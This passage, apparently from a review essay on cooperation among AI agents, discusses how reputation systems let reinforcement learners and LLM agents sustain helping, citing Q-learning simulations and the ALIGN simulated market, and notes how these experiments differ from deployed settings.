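Learners therefore need a lower starting point when reputations are easier to see, but they still need one. In 2021 Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues found the same kind of coordination problem in simulations of Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Agents had to settle both what reputations meant and how to assign them, and they often ended up in poor equilibria. Cooperation became stable when the researchers added some agents with fixed strategies and rewarded learners for using strategies that would do well against copies of themselves.

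The condition shows how fixed agents can encourage learners to help. If learners initially ignore reputation and a share f of donors are fixed discriminators, then a = f. With γ = 0.9 and every reputation visible, helping gives a learner a higher payoff than refusing once discriminators make up more than 37% of donors. People who already reward helpfulness could have the same effect in a mixed population of people and artificial agents, provided that the agents meet them often enough to learn from them.

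### Small games and deployed agents

The test closest to a commercial use is ALIGN's simulated market, with six sellers, six buyers and public reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and expensive customised products rose from 8% to 95% of purchases. Reviews had far less effect with GPT-4o Mini, raising high-quality production only from 0% to 13% and hardly changing average earnings.

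ALIGN gives each agent the whole public log, which is practical for a few dozen messages, but deployed agents would have much longer histories to read. For larger populations, Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would be enough for image scoring but not for simple standing.

The games also fix many conditions that a real operator could change. Every agent keeps its name, the prompt gives the payoffs, and in three of the four studies all the agents in a population use the same model. A deployed agent may not know what its help costs its owner or what a good reputation will be worth later. It may also meet agents whose owners change their models or names, which none of these experiments allowed.
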